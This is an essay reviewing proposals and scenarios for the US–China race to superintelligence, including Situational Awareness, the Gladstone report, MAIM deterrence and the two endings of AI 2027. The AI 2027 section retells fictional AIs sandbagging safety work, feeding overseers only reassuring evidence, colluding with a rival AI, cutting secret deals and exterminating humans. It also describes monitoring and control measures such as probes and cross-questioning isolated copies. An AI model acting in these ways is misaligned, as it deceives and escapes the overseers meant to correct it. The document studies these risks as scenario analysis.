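The argument that The Project would produce a wide lead rests mainly on security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner cites an expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme to improve security, if it made this its first priority, and that getting the probability below 10 per cent would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can threaten people with prison for leaking or draw on the experience of its spy agencies. He wants data centres to have no outside connections and the physical protection of a military base. Researchers would work in sealed rooms like those where officials read classified documents, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran.

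These security measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner answers that it is better to move at 90 per cent of the present pace and keep the secrets safe than to move at full pace and have everything stolen. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose two countries advance at the same pace and one is two years ahead. If security slows the leader to 90 per cent of that pace, its lead lasts 20 years; at half the pace, it lasts four.

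*Implications of the AI Security Gap* gives reasons to expect strict security to slow research substantially. Researchers would need permission to run certain experiments or use certain tools, so each round of trial and error would take much longer. Safety research would also be harder, because most of it consists of probing the most capable model available, and strict security keeps most people away from that model. Aschenbrenner wants the lead partly to allow time for this safety research, which the measures protecting the lead would hinder.

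Better security might also be possible without a takeover. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and national security leaders, who are drawing up a technical plan to protect advanced AI from hostile states. If private laboratories could follow such a plan, the government could help them with vetting and intelligence and leave them separate. Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies could ever do enough.

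### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that security, if it works, could provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman wrote shortly after a congressional commission had called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme. They accept for the sake of argument the two beliefs behind such a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

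They then consider how China would respond to an American project. If Chinese spies can get in, China steals the research and keeps pace. If spies cannot get in, China faces permanent inferiority and may use force while it can still work. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping to avoid a wider war. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in one place, where a single attack could do more damage.

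Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this dilemma and reject them all. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might conceal how close it was, but a project that size is very hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety, which is the narrow lead Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid.

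The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. A country whose spies obtain only last year's methods is still a year behind. Attacking a nuclear power also risks national survival, so a losing government might prefer to accept terms. Still, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a wider American lead gives China a stronger reason to attack, and Aschenbrenner treats this danger too lightly.

They add that a decisive advantage over every rival would probably require a sudden leap in AI ability, which would leave developers very little time to adapt their methods of control. The same leap that would make winning attractive would therefore also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

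Their alternative is for both countries to hold back. They think fear alone would drive the race, and they call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

In this example, a little trust might be enough. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

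But this depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If a government put that at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other side would not race before it held back itself. At 10 or above, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect the winner to risk war, an uncontrollable AI and the collapse of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner (2024) thinks controlling superintelligence is a solvable problem, and a government that agreed with him would value winning much more highly.

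### The Gladstone report

The most detailed case for a national project is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security. The paper draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. The Harrises blacked out parts of the published text and did not name most of their sources, so readers cannot check some of its most alarming claims.

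They concede much of what Katzke and Futerman say. Everyone they consulted agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it. They expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American effort, for instance by quietly delaying the transformers and generators that American data centres buy from Chinese factories. The former operators who inspected one large data centre described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion site. Its head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

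Sabotage can also lead to theft. A team that loses its secure data centre during a race must either stop work or move to a less secure one, where spies can reach the weights. Harris and Harris conclude that defences against spying are not enough without defences against physical attack. They want a new data centre in a remote area because the teams they know of that have studied the question do not think anyone could upgrade an existing one to the necessary standard.

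Situational Awareness answers the objection that a national project would provoke China by arguing that China will steal and sabotage with or without one. It argues that a private company close to superintelligence would threaten China just as much and be much easier to attack. It also denies that the United States currently has a lead. Chinese agencies are free to spy on American companies and American agencies are not, so China may learn of a breakthrough before Washington does.

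They would therefore secure the laboratories before speeding up research, and slow China down throughout. They would begin offensive operations against Chinese AI projects on the first day, because the operators they interviewed did not believe that defence alone could protect the project. They reject cooperation with China for now, arguing that trust is missing and reliable verification is years away. But they want the project to help develop verification methods so that a deal becomes possible later.

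Harris and Harris make a good case that leaving AI to private companies would not prevent theft or sabotage. They make a weaker case that a national project would not worsen either one. Chinese leaders would have little doubt about what a government project already attacking their laboratories meant for American policy, whereas they might be unsure what to infer from a company's breakthrough.

How much worse depends on how hard China is already trying. Harris and Harris think it could hardly try harder, and cite a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure and reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. *How did Leopold do?*, a later evaluation of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds little or no evidence of a Chinese drive to scale up AI. It notes that Beijing has discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government in a hurry to build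 AGI would be more likely to welcome.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he called this the "saving grace" for American security. A large government project would alert them, which is a further difficulty for his proposal. He expects them to notice anyway as AI companies grow to be worth trillions of dollars, and perhaps they would. But he also wants the project to start early, which would alert them sooner.

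### Who would be in charge

A wide lead makes caution possible, but whoever is in charge still has to choose it. Aschenbrenner would rather have the government in charge than a company's chief executive, because laws, courts and elections have restrained American leaders for more than two centuries and because generals can refuse illegal orders. He warns that the head of an AI company might be able to overthrow the government without help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them.

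Katzke and Futerman point out that a national project would give the few people who controlled the AI a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over China. An official whose AI did the work of soldiers and civil servants would depend on fewer people who could refuse to cooperate.

Harris and Harris share this concern and propose several checks. The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, while AI companies did most of the technical work. Private investors would pay for more capable systems in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve the riskiest training runs, and overseers would speak directly to the researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025)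 goes further, recommending that risk thresholds be set in advance at which development must halt, and that technical staff as well as leaders be able to call an emergency pause. Harris and Harris accept that such checks slow progress, so each one reduces the lead that the project is meant to protect.

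## Theft, retaliation and two endings in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the American government eventually does much of what Aschenbrenner recommended. It imposes strict security on the leading laboratory and, in one of the two endings, merges the other companies into it. But it acts only after China has stolen a powerful model, and its lead is months rather than the two years he hoped for.

### Writing forward from the present

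Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021. They started with the months up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again, many times. About 25 tabletop exercises and the outside reviewers, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical AI research, informed their guesses about what would happen next. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text in a livelier style.

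The team began without a particular ending in mind. It first finished the race ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone, then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The race ending is therefore the team's forecast of what was most plausible, whereas for the slowdown ending it decided in advance that humans would stay in control and looked for the most likely way for that to happen. Kokotajlo had complained in 2021 about writers who work in much this way.

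AI 2027's forecast becomes less certain as it goes on. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. During 2027, AI begins to speed up its own development, which is much harder to forecast. Both endings take place after October 2027, when the team has to guess the strategies of AI systems that outperform the best humans in most fields. The team compares this to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

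Writing step by step also tends to make events move too fast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a post by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observed that nobody connected with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story. A writer who always picks the most plausible next step leaves out delays and surprises, which are individually unlikely, although a few nearly always occur. The same problem affects the story's political decisions. If each of ten decisions were 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole sequence would have about an 11 per cent chance of happening. An ending can therefore be the most likely single path and still be improbable. The post nonetheless agreed with the scenario's grim forecast, and put the loss of human control only slightly later, mostly in 2028.

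### Theft and retaliation

In the story, China's General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 the hawks in his party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he starts to nationalise AI research. Companies must share their findings, and over the next year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The government builds a secure zone for its main data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends most of the country's new AI chips there.

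This still leaves China short of compute, so Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. China's intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain would detect the theft and tighten its security. The current model, Agent-1, will soon be out of date, but if they wait for a better one, they may no longer be able to get in.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027, a model that triples the pace of its research on algorithms. The company keeps the model's full abilities secret from all but a few hundred people, several of whom are Chinese spies. In February it briefs the US government, and someone raises the possibility of nationalising the company. The President's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract. These come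 too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2.

The President retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage, because 40 per cent of China's AI compute is now in the secure zone, which China created to pool its talent and chips and which has no outside network connections. The Harrises' plan to attack Chinese AI projects from the first day of an American one would run into the same obstacle if China had centralised in time. In AI 2027, both governments then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

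The stolen model helps DeepCent less than its leaders hoped. The company has fewer chips, so it can improve Agent-2 only half as fast as OpenBrain improves its own systems. By August DeepCent is two months behind, and American security has become too tight for it to steal another model, so it will have to train its own.

That month the White House realises that an intelligence explosion is under way. Officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an enemy blind and defenceless. They wiretap OpenBrain's employees and catch the last Chinese spy. They also prepare to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry. The Pentagon draws up its plan for kinetic strikes on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group plans for an AI that escapes human control, and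 worries mainly that such an AI would ally itself with a foreign power.

American diplomats also consider what an arms control treaty might look like. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But the administration would rather widen its lead, and Chinese diplomats propose talks but make no progress. Even the doves in Beijing recommend another theft.

Some of this escalation fits a security dilemma, but much of it does not, because China has in fact stolen the weights and the United States does intend to stay ahead for good. Better information about each other's intentions would not have reassured either government.

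### The choice in October 2027

By September, OpenBrain's safety researchers have several reasons to distrust Agent-4, the model that now does most of the company's research. The test with random noise suggested that it was holding back on safety work. Probes, which look for signs of particular topics in a model's internal activity, have found signs of deception and AI takeover in Agent-4's, sometimes during unrelated tasks, although they are prone to false alarms. The researchers have also deliberately trained some models to be hostile, and found that their current methods could not reliably detect or remove the hostility. Agent-4 could therefore be misaligned without anyone knowing, though this result doesn't show that it is.

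In the story, Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The company's leaders do not know this, and they depend on Agent-4 to protect their network from Chinese hackers.

In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with support from India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House has also begun to worry that OpenBrain is too powerful, and sets up the Oversight Committee, made up of officials and company managers. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

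The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is thin and that DeepCent is close behind. The chief executive claims to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at nearly full speed. This compromise is attractive because it seems to require almost no sacrifice.

The committee votes 6–4 in both branches, so two members switching sides would turn one ending into the other. *AI 2027* adds in a side note that Agent-4's scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed. The committee would then have nothing to vote on, and events would presumably follow the race ending.

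### The race ending

The committee votes to continue. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only purpose is to gather power and remove threats so that Agent-4 can flourish.

OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027. From the company's emails and messages, Agent-5 learns what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee and what would reassure it, and it makes sure that the members see only reassuring evidence. The committee, delighted at the prospect of beating China, gives it more freedom. *AI 2027* argues that Agent-5 would win over these officials even if it were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because it is telling powerful people something that many of them already believe, and they have plenty of other problems to worry about.

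By now DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary badly wants a pause. He realises that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their arguments about the risk of misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

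Within weeks, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people have any real chance of keeping control of their future.

In early 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, so instead of warning Beijing it makes a deal with Agent-5 to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. American commanders overcome their discomfort and take humans out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones in which AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the factories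 are producing a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two governments end the build-up by accepting a treaty that the AIs have proposed, and everyone welcomes it. Each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system that is supposed to help both nations flourish but is actually a compromise between the goals of two misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 waits while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. By 2030 its factories have spread so far that humans are in the way, and in the middle of the year it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

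The United States and China never fight a war in this ending. Their rivalry is fatal because it keeps giving officials a reason to trust their AI. It decides the committee's vote in October, helps Agent-5 gain more freedom in November, and brings AI into the armed forces in 2028, by which time the AIs are exaggerating the threat themselves.

### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, it leaves Agent-4 running but locks the memory that the model's half a million copies share, so that they have to communicate in English messages that weaker AIs can check. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which multiplies its safety expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks about the same research. Because the copies cannot coordinate, they tell contradictory lies. The researchers find that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries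 it meant to use to make its successor loyal to itself, and the company then turns it off.

The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so it cannot plot much without somebody noticing. It speeds up research less than a third as much as Agent-4 did.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of this caution. It spends October training a model weaker than the one it had in September, while DeepCent rushes ahead. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. One critic of Aschenbrenner's essay had thought that the law and political division would block anything on this scale. In the story, the companies' leaders agree not to fight the measure in return for places in the merged project. *AI 2027* concedes in a note that it would be "a huge political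 and legal nightmare" if they resisted.

The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. A few people around the project fantasise about using its AIs to take over the world. Some hold back out of conscience and others out of fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The committee gives all its members access to the records of every conversation with the AIs, so that none can secretly get help against the others.

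By December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain now has far more compute. China fears that the Americans will build a lead it can never overcome. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. A note here refers to the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Diplomats discuss a joint pause, a single international research project, and an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Verification looks possible. Inspectors could check that chips are switched off, which would be reliable but very expensive. Or each country could fit its chips with devices that report what the chips are doing, provided the other country helped to design the devices and watched their installation. Each government would assume that the other had hidden some data centres. The reporting devices would make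 hidden sites matter less, because AI research depends on compute and a small secret site could not keep up with large monitored ones.

The AIs think a fairly strict scheme could work, but the talks fail for political reasons. Neither government wants to look like it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the devices would detect cheating. The United States then tightens its export controls.

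OpenBrain's researchers then find a training method that instils the right goals, and by January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2. This resolves, for the moment, the dilemma the American committee faced in October. DeepCent now faces the same dilemma with less expertise. It suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind. Party leaders order it to adopt a quick safety fix that everyone in the room thinks will probably work.

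In February the President asks a newer model, Safer-3, for advice. It outlines three strategies:

- The United States could hold its AI back, in which case China would overtake it.
- It could race hard, until it was able to crush China militarily or destroy it from within. China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one.
- It could make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted, reduced the risk of war and left more time for safety.

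The President decides to race. He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. The AI Futures Project calls racing the "We win, they lose" strategy, a phrase it credits to the investor Marc Andreessen.

The slowdown lasts only a few months. In April, OpenBrain develops Safer-4, the first superintelligence. The AIs wrote most of the evidence that it is safe, and some of the safety researchers beg for more time. The same argument led to the slowdown in October 2027, but this time OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The Americans avoid disaster because Safer-4 happens to be aligned.

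At a summit in June, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick but do agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly by sabotaging the tests.

In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what Safer-4 will offer it. The two AIs divide the resources of space roughly according to power, with most going to the American side, and DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do more or less as it likes on Earth. They also write a generous peace treaty for the public, designed so that its enforcement machinery will also enforce the secret bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Both governments accept, and people in both countries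 celebrate.

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China. The Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

### Peace between machines

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The committee and the President in 2027, then in practice Agent-5 | The President and a small committee, with growing reliance on their AIs |
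| The American lead | Grows from two months to three, then stops mattering when the AIs collude | Gone by December 2027, partly regained with seized compute |
| Why war does not come | Neither misaligned AI wants to fight the other | China hesitates, then its AI betrays it |
| Who rules | Consensus-1, after killing nearly everyone | A world government under American control, perhaps with the committee behind it |

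In both endings, AIs make peace after human diplomats have failed, and the treaties use the same mechanism. Each side gradually replaces its chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI, which will enforce the treaty. If one government tries to cheat when the work is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30 per cent of its own systems that now defend the agreement. Neither government can be sure of finding every hidden data centre, but it does not need to, because most of the other country's machines will help with the search.

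Governments find arms control hard because they cannot bind themselves in advance to keep their promises. A machine that both sides designed might bind them, but only if the people on each side know what it will enforce. Neither government knows this in the race ending of AI 2027, and only the White House knows it in the slowdown ending.

In the slowdown ending, the American government signs a peace treaty while knowing about a secret bargain that leaves China at America's mercy, and the Chinese government falls two years later. Chinese leaders who read the story would have good reason to distrust any treaty that American AIs had helped write.

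It is also unclear who rules afterwards. The committee controls the AIs, and eventually it must either hand that power to democratic institutions or use it to subvert them. The AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible. Members who object to a power grab could alert Congress, and if the committee split, its AIs would no longer all serve one side. But some members might be ambitious, or afraid of what an honest investigation would find about them. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview about the group's later work, were more pessimistic and summarized the endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

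The team endorses neither ending as a plan. It says the slowdown ending rests on optimistic assumptions about how easy it is to align an AI, and describes that ending as a way to muddle through with luck and with virtuous people winning the power struggles. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and invites them to publish their own scenarios. Axios reported in 2026 that the team recommends a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly and openly.

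### Objections to the plot

Other countries do little in the story. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the British government learns nothing. America's closest allies later get limited access to Agent-3. When the truth comes out, European leaders hold summits and accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, but no government acts on the accusation. Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal, hints at "strategic countermeasures" in 2028, but the story never returns to the matter.

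Some of these countries have more influence than the scenario gives them. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and most American AI chips come from Taiwan. The scenario's timetable partly justifies the allies' passivity, since an embargo on new equipment would take years to have much effect and the AIs become superintelligent within months. Their passivity would be much harder to believe if the takeoff were slower.

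A later scenario, *Europe 2031*, makes an American ally the main character and is hardly more encouraging. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike summarises it as leaving Europe to choose between becoming an American protectorate, turning to China and fading into irrelevance, but objects that this depends on a chain of assumptions about AI, economics and geopolitics. Europe's helplessness in *AI 2027* depends on a similar chain of assumptions.

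The refused treaty is easier to defend, at least at first. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that a durable system for governing AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than cooperation. On that view, Chinese overtures would be expected to fail in August 2027, when most officials still think they can win. But by December in the slowdown ending, there is clearly a crisis. The two countries are level, China is considering war, and the engineers have a workable inspection scheme. Both governments must be very proud and mistrustful to refuse a treaty at this point.

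Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and Chinese officials to make sure that their own side does not. A president whose advisers shared this mistrust might well turn down the General Secretary's concessions. The argument is strongest against a treaty that relies on each country to police itself, and weaker against the kind the diplomats in the story discuss, in which foreign inspectors monitor the chips. In the slowdown ending, the American government is the one that makes a treaty in bad faith.

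*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of AI 2027 on the AI Futures Project's blog, makes competition among American companies the obstacle to a pause. Three of them are nearly level, and DeepCent is more than six months behind before it steals Agent-2. Beating China is therefore a weak reason to rush, but any company that slows down loses to its domestic rivals. One cautious committee could no longer stop the race, because the government would have to restrain all three companies together.

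The coup in China raises a different doubt because it goes so smoothly. A government with nuclear weapons, a huge army and a ruling party that has spent decades guarding against a coup falls without bloodshed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives some reason to think this could happen, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. DeepCent-2 is well placed to do that, because by 2030 it is embedded in the Chinese military and advises the government. This makes the government's fall believable, but it does less to explain why nobody resists or why free elections follow so easily. The team's general answer to such doubts is a comparison with chess. If the AIs are that much better at strategy, a human's failure to see how they would win is weak evidence that they couldn't. That is a fair answer, but the same argument could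 defend almost any plot.

The killing in the race ending goes just as smoothly. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed this last step and the assumption that only one side gains enormous powers from AI. The story supports his objection. By 2029 its medicine can cure most diseases, so its defences against biological weapons ought to have improved too. But in the plot, Consensus-1 runs the factories, the drones and most of the government, so it would control any defences.

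That answer depends on the earlier collusion between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. If the two AIs had stayed enemies, each would have had a reason to expose the other and help its own side prepare. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen broadly accepted the scenario's technical timeline but listed tensions between AIs among the things the scenario leaves out. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 does try to expose DeepCent-2 by warning that it is faking its loyalty, but the warning fails because it comes from the Americans.

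The *AI 2027* team has stood by its plot in its direct replies to critics. The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the story underestimated both China's chance of catching up and the public's anger at AI systems that can hack. In its reply, the team held to its prediction of a limited public response and promised a longer defence of the American lead, which *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* later listed under the title *Why America Wins*. The lead matters to both endings because, if DeepCent were level with OpenBrain in October 2027, the committee could not slow down in the hope of staying ahead, and a month later the President could not refuse a treaty on the grounds that he was winning.

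## Sabotage and deterrence in Superintelligence Strategy

In *AI 2027*, the American President tries sabotage with little effect, and the Pentagon's plan to bomb Chinese data centres is never carried out. Hendrycks and colleagues give sabotage a much larger role in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where the threat of it is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### A threat to survival either way

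Superintelligence Strategy reasons from the position of a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, the AI endangers everyone. If the rival keeps control, it may become strong enough to dominate or destroy the other government. Since its survival is at risk either way, the government disables the project before it is complete. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to begin a vastly expensive project that others will sabotage. This deterrence can work without a treaty as long as each government understands the other's position.

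In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no government would stake its existence on the chance that a rival would keep control of its AI and then leave everyone else alone. For instance, American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will behave this way from its recommendation that governments stabilize the standoff because it is the safest likely route to superintelligence. The prediction depends on what governments believe about one another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that a government will hold back only if it is confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously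 and would escalate to stop it. It must also expect that escalation to either succeed or end in total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it guessed correctly that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz therefore finds it strange that Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default.

### The ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, and tells a government what its rival is building and how far it has got. Covert sabotage comes next. A government might steal the model's weights or interfere with training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable, so the developers may not realise that anyone has interfered. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply are the next step, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. At the top, a government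 attacks many data centres at once or threatens things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, but the threat of them matters because a developer cannot easily guard against it. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

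*Superintelligence Strategy* compares its measures for keeping the standoff stable to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Governments would likewise agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They would also make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. Data centres would be far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. (*Plan A* goes further and places some within a rival's reach.) Better cyberattacks would give leaders an alternative to bombing.

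Inspections would help governments distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections, because an AI could examine secret code and report only whether the site was following the rules. They also want strict controls on chip smuggling, since the threat of sabotage may not deter a rogue regime or an extremist group.

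These measures conflict with the plans for strict security in *Situational Awareness* and the Gladstone report. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of computer security for AI companies, because rivals need to see what the companies are doing and need a way to stop them without bombing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), favour deterrence but consider it dangerously unstable if the threat of missiles is all that remains. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better security to keep weights away from terrorists, so governments would have to keep criminals out of these systems while leaving them open to rival governments.

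### The case against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues developed MAIM partly as an alternative to the government project that a congressional commission proposed in 2024. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, filled with chips and leading researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Like Katzke and Futerman, they doubt that the United States could hide the project or that China would wait for it to finish without interfering.

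*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the possible outcomes of a US project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence as a tree. For the project to succeed, China must refrain from sabotage, and the United States must stay ahead, control the intelligence explosion and obtain a decisive weapon. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before (an invented figure), the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. The other branches end in escalation, American defeat or human extinction. Even a project that stays ahead and under control can leave the United States worse off if it produces no decisive weapon, because the balance of power hardly changes but Beijing has watched Washington try to gain a monopoly.

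Mowshowitz finds the tree too pessimistic. He argues that countries have rarely attacked to stop a rival from growing stronger, even when it would have made strategic sense, and that a successful strike need not lead to wider war. He agrees that it would be unwise to race China without knowing how to control the result, especially if China had not been trying very hard.

Hendrycks and colleagues also dismiss a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They conclude that a treaty needs a threat of force behind it, and that sabotage could supply that threat.

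### When an attack pays

A government deciding whether to attack can compare the loss it expects to prevent with the harm it expects from the conflict. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's success ruins the government, *L* the loss if it does, *q* the chance that sabotage works and *C* the harm from the conflict. The government attacks when *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The numbers below are invented and show only how the terms interact.

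| Case | *q* | *p* | *L* | *C* | *q* × *p* × *L* | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| The rival hides or disperses its project | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 15 | No |
| The rival credibly threatens retaliation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 35 | 30 | No |
| The rival offers convincing reassurance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 18 | No |
| The government has only a cheap cyberattack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

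The three middle cases correspond to three ways of averting an attack: protecting the project, threatening to punish an attacker, and making the peaceful alternative more attractive. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, describes them in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He adds that when a state has very little to lose by attacking, even a small chance of success can justify an attack, as in the last row. This helps explain why hacking seems so much more likely than bombing.

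Protection can also lead a government to attack sooner. Suppose the rival will finish dispersing its project next year, so that *q* will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The net payoff of an attack is 10 now but would be −5 next year. The government has to attack now or give up the option, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want an agreement against fortifying data centres.

So far, *p* covers only the danger from a rival that succeeds, but Hendrycks and colleagues also count the danger from a rival that loses control of its AI. If loss of control has a 20 per cent chance and would be just as ruinous, the total chance of ruin rises from 0.5 to 0.6 (0.2 plus half of the remaining 0.8), and the attack in the starting case would be worth 36 instead of 30. Reassurance about the rival's intentions does not reduce this added risk.

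A government can only guess at these quantities, and Mueller stresses that its beliefs about AGI matter more than the truth. Leaders who wrongly believe that a rival is about to become invincible have the same reason to attack as they would if they were right.

### Why a bargain may not hold

The calculation leaves out negotiation. Fighting harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that each would prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and found essentially two reasons why rational governments fight anyway. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to the approach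 of superintelligence and finds the second more worrying.

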